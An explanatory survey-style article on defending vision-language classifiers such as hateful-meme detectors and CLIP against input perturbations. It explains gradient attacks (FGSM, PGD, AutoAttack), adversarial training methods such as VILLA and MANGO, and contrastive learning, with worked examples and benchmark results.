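# Adversarial training and contrastive learning as defences for vision-language classifiers, and when combining them fails to help

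## Vision-language classifiers and the ways their inputs can be disturbed

A vision-language classifier is a machine-learning model that uses an image and a text to assign a class. Social media companies use such models to find hateful memes, which are often offensive only because of how the picture and words combine. Others use them to sort photographs into categories by comparing each photograph with the categories' names. In both tasks, a small change to the input can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Some of these changes are too faint for a person to notice, while others are easy to see, such as a smudged caption.

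Two training methods are meant to make these models more robust to disturbed inputs. Adversarial training penalises a model's errors on inputs that its developers have altered to cause them. Contrastive learning rewards the model for giving similar internal representations to related inputs, such as a meme and a blurred copy of it. The two methods seem complementary, and researchers have combined them. The combination improved performance on some datasets, didn't help on others, and occasionally made the model worse.

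### From input to label

The survey *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) divides vision-language models into single-stream and dual-stream systems, according to how they learn the connection between image and text. Fusion models such as UNITER are single-stream and process image and text together in one network. CLIP is dual-stream and processes them in separate networks, comparing only the outputs.

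A fusion model that detects hateful memes needs both the text and the image. The words "back where she belongs" are offensive over a picture of a woman at a kitchen sink, but would not be over a photograph of a rescued cat on a sofa. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023), a study of hateful-meme detectors, uses a typical processing chain. Google's text recognition software extracts the words from the picture, and a tokenizer splits them into short pieces. Separately, an object detector, Faster R-CNN, picks out 36 regions of the image, such as the woman and the sink. Each region becomes a list of numbers called its region feature. *Stacked Cross Attention for Image-Text Matching* (2018) describes the common version of this detector, in which the list has 2,048 entries, averaged over the region.

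UNITER then combines the two (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). It adds seven numbers to each region feature for the place and size of its box, and a code to each word piece for its position in the sentence. It converts both to embeddings (vectors) of the same length and passes the whole sequence through a transformer, a network in which every element's vector takes in information from all the others. The vector for "belongs" therefore depends on the sink. The sequence also includes a marker that stands for no word or region. Its final vector summarises the pair, and a last layer turns that summary into a probability that the meme is hateful. Other detectors combine text and image later. One tested in *HateProof* runs a text model and an image model independently and merges their features only at the end.

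*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. To classify a photograph of a dog, a user writes the candidate classes into a template ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a horse"), then runs each caption through the text encoder and the photograph through the image encoder. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and predicts the class with the highest similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the user needs no training images of the candidate classes.

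A confident prediction can rest on a small difference in similarity. Suppose an image's similarities are 0.29 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.21 for horse. The classifier turns these into probabilities by dividing each by a constant, the temperature, and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1. With a temperature of 0.01, the result is 98% dog and 2% cat, although the two similarities differ by only 0.04. Attacks can move similarities by much more than that. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.285 between 10,000 ImageNet photographs and their correct labels. An attack aimed at the label cut this average to 0.120.

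### Where a disturbance enters, and what it looks like

A meme usually reaches a classifier as a single picture file, so an outsider has to start by changing the pixels. Changes over the lettering can make the text recognition software return wrong words or none, while changes elsewhere shift the boxes that the object detector draws and the region features inside them. If a platform collects the text separately, as with a typed post beside a picture, an attacker can edit the characters directly. Outsiders can't enter region features into the system, but they can compute an image that produces chosen features. Developers can disturb the features themselves during training.

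The operator of a CLIP classifier normally writes the class names, so an attacker can change only the image. When CLIP's text encoder processes text from untrusted sources, for example to sort news items or guide an image generator, an attacker can change the text too.

Most research concentrates on pixel changes that the attacker computes from the model's own gradients, within a fixed limit. Text is harder to change without altering its meaning. An attacker can swap letters for look-alikes, add typos or emojis, split words, or insert a new word, and researchers usually cap the number of edits. But even one edit can change the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of CLIP's text encoder, gives the example of a single changed letter that turns "bear" into "beer", after which an image generator would be correct to draw a beer. The study therefore also tests attacks under constraints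 meant to preserve the caption's meaning.

Cruder disturbances need no computation on the model. Aggarwal and colleagues assembled nine that anyone with a free image editor could approximate:

- **Text area:** the word "LOVE" in tiny type at a random spot, a blur over the lettering, or salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) over the lettering.
- **Whole image, noise:** salt-and-pepper noise at a low and a high setting.
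- **Whole image, structured effects:** a "newsprint" effect that redraws the picture in clusters of dots, and a "spread" effect, low and high, that swaps pixels with one another for a jittery look.
- **Both at once:** the added "LOVE" together with salt-and-pepper noise over the image.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A claim of robustness only makes sense relative to a set of allowed changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made that set central to the subject. For images, it is nearly always defined by a limit on how much each pixel value may change, called the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 permits one step up or down, the smallest change the file can record. At 8/255, a value of 120 may end anywhere between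 112 and 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range, which is easy to overlook in a busy photograph.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to pixel values can matter. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size *m* and an attacker moves each value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 590*m*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only about 1.5*m*. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest bit of an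 8-bit image.

Their recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each colour value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the direction of change for each value and moves every value by the full budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, rather than to produce the best possible attack.

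Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α, and after each step moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The symbol Π stands for that correction. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, it usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM does.

PGD can still fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss function. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to search. A developer can cause this by accident, since multiplying all the model's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions. The model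 then appears robust to PGD but is as fragile as before.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a standard battery of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different losses, a third gradient-based attack (FAB), and a search that needs no gradients (Square Attack). Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they found lower robustness than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. Some CLIP studies run only part of the battery. *Robust CLIP* (2024), for instance, used only the two PGD versions.

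Gradients are harder to use when attacking text or region-based fusion models. Letters can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, so attackers on text try many candidate edits and keep the most damaging. In region-based fusion models, the object detector discards overlapping boxes, and gradients don't pass cleanly through that step.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. It is the hardest test, and the usual one for CLIP, whose weights are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, argue that real attackers often fall between these two cases because they have partial knowledge of the system. Some may have the dataset the company used to train its detector,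 and can train a substitute to attack in its place. Others may know which object detector supplies the region features, because companies often use a public one unchanged. Still others have only general-purpose image classifiers to practise on.

A model-independent attack uses no information about the model. The nine disturbances in *HateProof* are of this kind, although Aggarwal and colleagues also describe them as partial-knowledge attacks because the attacker knows the detector uses both words and pixels. Attacks can be much more effective with full access to the model. Against the detectors of Evtimov and colleagues, a full-access attack flipped the classification of up to 98% of the memes that had been classified correctly, while random noise of the same magnitude flipped only about 5 to 8%.

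Disturbances should not all be ranked on one scale, though, because a model that survives the white-box test may not survive the others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a mid-grey pixel black or white, a change of well over 100/255, which is far outside a budget of 8/255. The newsprint effect rearranges the texture of the whole image. Training against tiny changes chosen to fool the model may or may not protect it against large changes that are not, so this has to be tested.

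### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure and means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. Evtimov and colleagues instead report a flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong. If a detector gets 60% of clean memes right and an attack flips half of those, its robust accuracy is 30%.

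Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If a test set holds 20 hateful memes and 80 harmless ones, a detector that labels every meme harmless is 80% accurate but finds no hateful memes. A stricter measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the fraction of memes given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the fraction of the class's memes that the detector finds) for each class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. This detector's macro-F1 is 0.44, because its F1 for hateful memes is zero.

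A detector that finds 12 of the 20 hateful memes and raises 8 false alarms has an accuracy of 84%. Its F1 is 0.60 for the hateful class and 0.90 for the harmless one, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.75. If an attack hides 8 more of the hateful memes, so that the detector finds only 4, accuracy falls to 76% and macro-F1 falls further, to 0.55. Aggarwal and colleagues chose macro-F1 because two of their three datasets have unequal classes.

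Suppose three defences each raise this detector's score under attack from 0.55 to 0.60. The invented figures below show how much the defences can still differ.

| | Clean macro-F1 | Macro-F1 under attack | Loss to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Defence A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Defence B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Defence C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Defence A has made the detector more robust without making it worse on ordinary memes. Defence B has improved the detector in general, but the attack still does as much damage as before. Defence C has almost eliminated the damage, but the detector now does much worse on ordinary memes, which are most of what it classifies.

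CLIP shows a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In the tests of *Robust CLIP*, the undefended model had the best clean accuracy on datasets the defended models were not trained on, but failed completely under attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, identify a significant decline in clean accuracy as a drawback of adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training applied to a pretrained model. The loss in clean accuracy and the gain in robustness vary considerably between defences. Waseda and colleagues compared several such methods on 16 zero-shot datasets, using AutoAttack at 4/255. TGA-ZSR averaged 51.1% on clean images and 10.3% under attack, while PMG-AFT averaged 43.1% and 23.6%.

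## Adversarial training on image and text features: method and benchmark results

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on its training examples as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging versions of those examples that an attacker could make within a set limit. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

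Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over examples. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked input. In practice, a training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of examples and then updates the weights.

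If the loss were low for every perturbation in S, no attack within S could succeed, whatever its method. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S, and it depends on finding the worst δ, which PGD can miss. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. These experiments used small pictures of digits and objects, and they do not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss.

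Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, cite drops of as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image datasets. In language models, however, adversarial training had improved results on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues therefore used it to reduce overfitting rather than to defend against attacks. They perturbed word embeddings while fine-tuning two language models, and the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

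### How VILLA works

In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to fusion models. Their method, VILLA, was also meant to improve accuracy on clean inputs. They did not attack the finished models or report robust accuracy. This omission matters because Aggarwal and colleagues later used VILLA to defend hateful-meme detectors.

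Given this goal, Gan and colleagues didn't need real adversarial images or sentences, so they could perturb the fusion network's inputs directly. They perturb the image region features after the object detector has produced them, so no gradient has to pass through the detector. They perturb the word embeddings for text, so they don't have to find replacement words that keep the sentence's meaning. They leave the position encodings unchanged.

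VILLA disturbs one modality at a time. With v for the region features and w for the word embeddings, the training loss for one example is:

L(v, w) + max over δ of L(v + δ, w) + max over η of L(v, w + η) + β · R

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean pair. The next two are the losses on a perturbed image with clean text and on a clean image with perturbed text. R is a consistency term with weight β, which is between 1 and 2 in the experiments.

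A limit ε applies to the length of δ and of η, each computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A pixel budget instead limits each value separately. If δ had length 1 and were spread evenly over 36 regions of 2,048 numbers each, it would change every number by about 0.004. A δ of the same length could instead put most of the change into a single region.

The consistency term compares the model's predictions on clean and disturbed inputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so VILLA adds the divergences in both directions. For example, if the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "cat" 10% on a clean input, a disturbance that lowers "dog" to 85% produces a symmetric divergence of 0.02. One that lowers "dog" to 60% produces a divergence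 of 0.54. The term thus penalises a loss of confidence even when the predicted label stays the same. Contrastive learning also encourages consistency, but in the model's embeddings instead of its final probabilities.

For a photograph with the question "What animal is on the grass?", one training update runs as follows:

1. The detector and tokenizer produce v and w. The model computes its answer probabilities for the clean pair.
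2. The program draws small random starting values for δ and η.
3. The model processes the pair with the disturbed image and the pair with the disturbed text. The program computes the label losses and the KL terms.
4. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, shows how to change δ and η to raise these losses. The program divides each gradient by its own length, takes a step in that direction, and scales the perturbation back if it exceeds ε.
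5. The same backward pass also yields gradients for the model's weights. The program stores these and returns to step 3.
6. After three rounds, the program averages the stored gradients and updates the weights once.

Step 5 contains the "free" part, which Gan and colleagues took from FreeLB. Standard PGD training discards the weight gradients from the intermediate rounds and learns only from the final perturbation. FreeLB keeps them, so the model learns from three differently perturbed copies of each example. This saves computation relative to PGD training, but VILLA still needs about three times as much per update as ordinary training.

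Gan and colleagues applied the procedure during pretraining and again during fine-tuning on each task. In pretraining, UNITER learns general skills by predicting hidden words and whether a caption belongs to an image.

### What VILLA gained

VILLA raised UNITER-large's accuracy from 74.02 to 74.87 on VQA, a test of short questions about photographs. On VCR, where the model must choose both an answer and the reason for it, the score rose from 62.8 to 65.7. Most other results also improved, by about a point or less. A few fell slightly, such as from 86.34 to 86.22 on one test of locating a described object.

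Fine-tuning contributed more than pretraining at both model sizes:

| Where adversarial training was used | UNITER-base, average over six tasks | UNITER-large, average over VQA and VCR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 78.06 | 73.32 |
| Pretraining only | 78.57 | 73.80 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.88 | 74.53 |
| Both stages | 79.21 | 75.22 |

(The paper prints 72.32 for the first large-model average, but the four scores behind it average 73.32. The printed gains for that model are therefore a point too high.)

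The fine-tuning result is useful in practice because pretraining is by far the longer stage. The comparison does give VILLA an advantage in computation. Gan and colleagues gave both versions of UNITER-base 200,000 pretraining updates, but half of VILLA's were adversarial, and each of those took three times as much computation as a standard update.

Perturbing both images and text helped UNITER-base only slightly more than perturbing one of them. It scored 73.59 on VQA with both and 73.50 with either alone. The large model gained somewhat more from perturbing both, scoring 65.18 on the VCR validation set, against 64.63 with text alone and 64.51 with images alone.

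The consistency term mattered more, at least on VQA. Fine-tuning UNITER-base with plain FreeLB raised its VQA score only from 72.70 to 72.82, while VILLA's version, which adds the KL term, reached 73.29. So a good part of VILLA's gain on VQA came from keeping predictions steady under perturbation, not just from training on the correct label for perturbed inputs. On VCR, FreeLB alone achieved most of the gain.

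Gan and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting. They fine-tuned LXMERT, a model that processes image and text separately before fusing them, with and without VILLA. The VILLA version had lower training accuracy but higher validation accuracy, as one would expect if it had overfitted less.

None of this shows that VILLA resists attacks. Training limits the length of each perturbation to ε, but replacing a word can move its embedding much further than that, and altering the pixels can do the same to the region features. Zhu and colleagues call an adversary that works on embeddings "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can reach points that correspond to no real word, but their comparison ignores this limit.

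### MANGO and nine tests of robustness

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020), who had all worked on VILLA, tested whether its gains carried over to harder conditions. They used "robustness" broadly but explicitly excluded adversarial attacks. Their nine benchmarks test whether a model can handle reworded questions, logical combinations of questions, edited photographs, and changes in which answers are common.

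Li and colleagues also introduced MANGO, a faster way to produce perturbations. VILLA computes a new perturbation for every example, while MANGO trains a small network, the noise generator, to turn random numbers into a perturbation of fixed length. The generator doesn't take the example as input, so it has to learn noise that disrupts the model across examples. It is trained to raise the model's loss and the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the clean prediction, while the model is trained to lower both. Because such a small network can get stuck, they replace it with a new one at regular intervals. In a matched comparison, MANGO took 1.44 seconds per training step and VILLA took 1.92.

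MANGO's second component, random masking, sets some image region features to zero and inserts blank markers among the words. Training questions average about 6 words, while those in the VQA-LOL tests average 12 to 15, so the markers lengthen the training questions to reduce this mismatch.

The table gives the main results. Higher is better except in the two rows for edited images, which give the percentage of inconsistent answers.

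| Benchmark | What it tests | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | MANGO-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large | MANGO-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Reworded questions | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.80 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.33 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | Questions joined by "and", "or", "not" | 54.54 | 54.90 | 56.22 | 58.60 | 58.66 | 59.45 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | The same, with added questions about objects and captions | 50.00 | 56.17 | 56.49 | 55.95 | 58.29 | 60.50 |
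| VQA-Introspect | A reasoning question and its simpler sub-question both right | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.33 | 57.64 | 62.00 | 62.14 |
| GQA | Questions that need several steps | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.65 | 60.30 | 61.38 | 61.10 |
| IV-VQA (lower is better) | An irrelevant object erased | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.32 | 8.20 | 6.70 | 6.69 |
| CV-VQA (lower is better) | One of the counted objects erased | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.11 | 36.66 | 37.55 | 35.52 |
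| VQA-CP v2 | Common answers differ between training and test | 46.93 | 46.39 | 47.52 | 50.98 | 49.10 | 52.76 |
| GQA-OOD | Rare answers given more weight | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.15 | 53.65 | 55.26 | 56.40 |

VILLA improved accuracy on reworded questions at both model sizes, but mostly because it improved accuracy in general. On the original wording, UNITER-base scored 70.34 and VILLA-base scored 71.27. Rewording lowered UNITER-base's score by 5.8 points and VILLA-base's by 5.9. MANGO-base's score fell slightly less, by 5.4 points.

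The evidence from edited images is stronger because those benchmarks measure consistency directly. When an editing program erased an object irrelevant to the question, VILLA changed its answer about a sixth less often than UNITER did. Other edits tested counting. If the program removes one of three dogs, the model should lower its count by one. VILLA improved the base model on this test but made the large model slightly worse.

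VILLA did worst on VQA-CP v2. This dataset groups questions by their opening words and gives each group different common answers in training and testing, so a model that has learned to answer "white" whenever a question starts with "what color" will do badly. VILLA lowered accuracy from 46.93 to 46.39 for the base model and from 50.98 to 49.10 for the large one. The base result is weak evidence of harm, because the same paper elsewhere reports 47.29 for UNITER-base, and that discrepancy of 0.36 points is close to the supposed harm of 0.54. The large model's drop of almost two points is harder to dismiss.

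Li and colleagues suggest that VILLA's perturbations are too local to regularise the model strongly enough on this dataset. A simpler reason may be that a small disturbance around a training example keeps the example's label, so "white" remains the usual answer to questions about color and the model can go on relying on it. Yet VILLA did help on GQA-OOD, which also shifts the balance of answers, so this kind of shift doesn't always prevent it from helping. MUTANT, which adds image-question pairs designed to counter the bias, works much better on VQA-CP v2, scoring 69.52 compared with MANGO's best result of 52.76.

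To test how much of the benefit required adversarial noise, Li and colleagues also trained UNITER-base with Gaussian noise, which is drawn at random without regard to its effect on the model. Gaussian noise on the region features raised accuracy on reworded questions from 64.56 to 65.17, about half of MANGO's total gain. On images with an irrelevant object erased, it barely changed the rate of inconsistent answers, which learned noise cut from 8.47% to 7.52%. When they disturbed only the text, however, Gaussian noise scored higher on VQA-LOL Supplement than learned noise did, at 54.59 against 52.95. Masking then raised the score to 56.54, so much of MANGO's advantage on that benchmark came from making training questions resemble the test questions. Li and colleagues also chose the masking rates separately for each benchmark and found training sensitive to them.

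### Questions written to fool a model

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested VILLA on questions that people had written about photographs, trying to make the winner of a 2020 VQA competition answer incorrectly. Other people checked the results, which left 28,522 questions that the model had got wrong. People answered about 91% of the test questions correctly. UNITER-large scored 26.94% and VILLA-large 25.79%, both below the 27.39% scored by always giving the most common answer for the type of question. Many of these questions require counting or reading text in the picture, and small perturbations in training don't teach either skill.

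VILLA also lost its advantage on ordinary VQA questions in this study, where Sheng and colleagues trained all the models on their own selection of data. VILLA-large scored 72.29 and UNITER-large scored 73.57. One retraining doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that an improvement of less than a point can depend on the training set-up.

### What replaced region features

VILLA and MANGO date from when most leading fusion models relied on a separate object detector. Attack research has since moved to large vision-language models such as LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o, which answer in free text. In openly documented systems such as LLaVA, an image encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and passes a vector for each patch to a language model. Because there is no separate detector, an attacker with access to the weights can compute gradients from the answer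 back to the pixels. *V-Attack* (2025) describes an attack that uses several such models as stand-ins. The attack finds the internal features that match a word such as "dog" and shifts them towards "cat", producing altered images that also mislead models the attacker has no access to. Developers who harden CLIP by adversarial fine-tuning also perturb pixels.

Perturbing word embeddings has stayed in use longer. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline defence for text classifiers, with three steps per update as in VILLA. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, compared FreeLB with a KL-based consistency loss on a smaller model, and both achieved a ranking score of 57.53. For the larger model, the team dropped FreeLB, which multiplies training time, and kept the KL loss, which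 gave the same consistency benefits without that increase.

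## Contrastive learning as a defence: method and evidence when used alone

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two versions of the same input (a positive pair) similar embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of different inputs (negatives) apart. VILLA's consistency term resembles the first goal, but applies to predictions instead of embeddings. Without negatives, the encoder could give every input the same embedding, which would be stable but useless for classification.

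### The SimCLR loss

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled pictures. For each of the N pictures in a batch, the program makes two altered copies, called views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into an embedding h. A small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a second vector z, and the loss compares these. For a view i whose partner is view j, the loss is:

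ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all 2N − 1 other views in the batch. The fraction is the probability a softmax assigns to the correct partner, so the loss is low when the partner is easy to pick out. Researchers also call this kind of loss InfoNCE.

Take a batch of three photographs: a dog, a cat and a truck. They give six views, so each view has one partner and four negatives. Suppose every view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, the dog and cat views have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, and the truck views have a similarity of 0.1 to all the animal views. With τ = 0.5, the partner of a dog view contributes exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95 to the sum. The two cat views contribute 6.64 between them and the two truck views 2.44. The partner's share is 4.95/14.0, or 35%, and the loss is −log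 0.35 = 1.04. The same calculation for the other views and two other temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Loss for a dog or cat view | Loss for a truck view | Average over the batch | Share of the push on a dog view that comes from the cat views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 99% |

The last column comes from the gradient of the loss, in which each negative pushes the view away in proportion to exp(sim/τ). At a high temperature, much of the push comes from the truck, although it is already far away. At a low temperature, nearly all of the push separates the dog from the cat.

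Temperature also affects how much the loss rises when a disturbance moves a view. If one dog view's similarity to its partner falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so that the cats are now closer to the partner than it is, the partner's loss rises from 1.29 to 1.52 at τ = 1, but from 0.24 to 1.87 at τ = 0.1.

Real batches are much larger. Chen and colleagues used 4,096 pictures by default, which gives each view 8,190 negatives. After training, they discarded the projection head and trained a linear classifier on h, using labels for the first time. With their largest encoder, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.5%, matching that of a standard network trained with labels from the start.

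### Why similar embeddings steady a classifier

A linear classifier chooses between two classes by checking whether a score, w · h + b, is positive, where h is the input's embedding. If a disturbance moves the embedding by a distance d, the score changes by at most d times the length of w. So if the score is 0.6 and w has length 2, a shift smaller than 0.3 cannot change the answer. For embeddings of length 1, such a shift corresponds to a cosine similarity above 0.955 between the embeddings of the clean input and its altered copy.

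This argument covers any disturbance that leaves the embedding nearly unchanged. Training encourages that stability only for the alterations it applies, and the SimCLR experiments include an example of how narrow the effect can be. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues suspected that a network trained only on crops could match them by colour alone, and so learn embeddings that are stable under cropping but depend heavily on colour. Adding colour distortion blocks this shortcut. Increasing the distortion from an eighth of its default strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a SimCLR classifier from 59.6% to 63.2%.

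Gradient-based attacks are harder to defend against than changes of colour. SimCLR lowers the average loss over random alterations, while an attacker looks for the alteration that raises the loss most, and a random crop or blur is very unlikely to change the image in the same way. CLIP was also trained with a contrastive loss, yet the undefended model had no resistance to attack in *Robust CLIP*.

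The alterations also have to preserve the label. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but blurring a meme's caption may remove the word that made the meme hateful. A contrastive loss would then train the detector to ignore the difference between the hateful meme and the harmless version.

The expected protection therefore depends on what the developers use as positives. They may use ordinary altered copies of an input (as SimCLR does), copies produced by an attack, or different inputs with the same label.

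### Ordinary altered copies as positives

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested whether ordinary contrastive training makes image encoders harder to attack. They compared one encoder trained with labels to seven trained without them, all pretrained on ImageNet. Two of the seven, SimCLR and MoCoV3, use the InfoNCE loss. The attacks included perturbations computed for each image and universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to every image. The table shows scores before and after attack with the encoder frozen. Each attacked score is an average over several attacks, so the attacked scores are comparable only with each other.

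| Task | Trained with labels | SimCLR | MoCoV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 76.1 → 34.5 | 68.9 → 32.1 | 74.6 → 40.5 |
| Classification on other datasets | 74.6 → 31.2 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 80.5 → 40.3 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | 74.2 → 16.5 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 |
| Detection (finding people) | 86.1 → 18.0 | 87.7 → 13.1 | 87.3 → 18.5 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that encoders trained without labels are generally more robust on ImageNet than supervised ones. This is true of MoCoV3 but barely of SimCLR. Under attack, SimCLR lost 53% of its accuracy and the supervised encoder lost 55%, but SimCLR's remaining accuracy was still lower. On detection, SimCLR was clearly worse than the supervised encoder.

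Earlier versions of MoCo are also contrastive, so the contrastive loss doesn't explain MoCoV3's advantage either. The first version lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to additions to the network, such as a projection head in the second version and a prediction head in the third. They couldn't isolate each cause because the published models they used also differ in other ways. When they fine-tuned the whole network for a new classification task instead of freezing the encoder, the gap between supervised and self-supervised models narrowed considerably.

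### Attacked copies as positives

Adversarial contrastive learning replaces the random alteration with an attack. It uses PGD to find a perturbation that raises the contrastive loss by moving the embedding away from its partner and towards the negatives, then updates the encoder to bring the two back together. This is adversarial training with the contrastive loss in place of the label loss, so it needs no labels and already combines the two defences. RoCL and ACL, two methods from 2020, perturb the randomly cropped and recoloured views.

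A developer still has to add a classifier afterwards, and the encoder's robustness may not carry over. Pretraining teaches the encoder to tell individual pictures apart, whereas the classifier has to tell classes apart. An embedding can stay recognisably that of one particular dog and still cross the line between "dog" and "cat". Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, studied this problem and proposed a method, AdvCL, with three changes:

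- **An attack on the whole picture.** AdvCL keeps the two random views clean and adds the full image, perturbed, as a third. Attackers at test time alter full images, not crops.
- **A high-frequency view.** A fourth view contains only the fine detail of the picture, where attacks tend to concentrate their changes.
- **Substitute labels.** A separate pretrained network sorts the unlabelled pictures into clusters. AdvCL then adds ordinary adversarial training with the cluster numbers as labels, so that the encoder also learns to separate groups of similar pictures.

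They pretrained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with five-step PGD at 8/255, and attacked the finished classifiers at the same budget. One set of classifiers kept the encoder frozen and trained only a linear layer on clean images. The other used adversarial training to fine-tune the whole network. The results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Pretraining | Frozen encoder: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial fine-tuning: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
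|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

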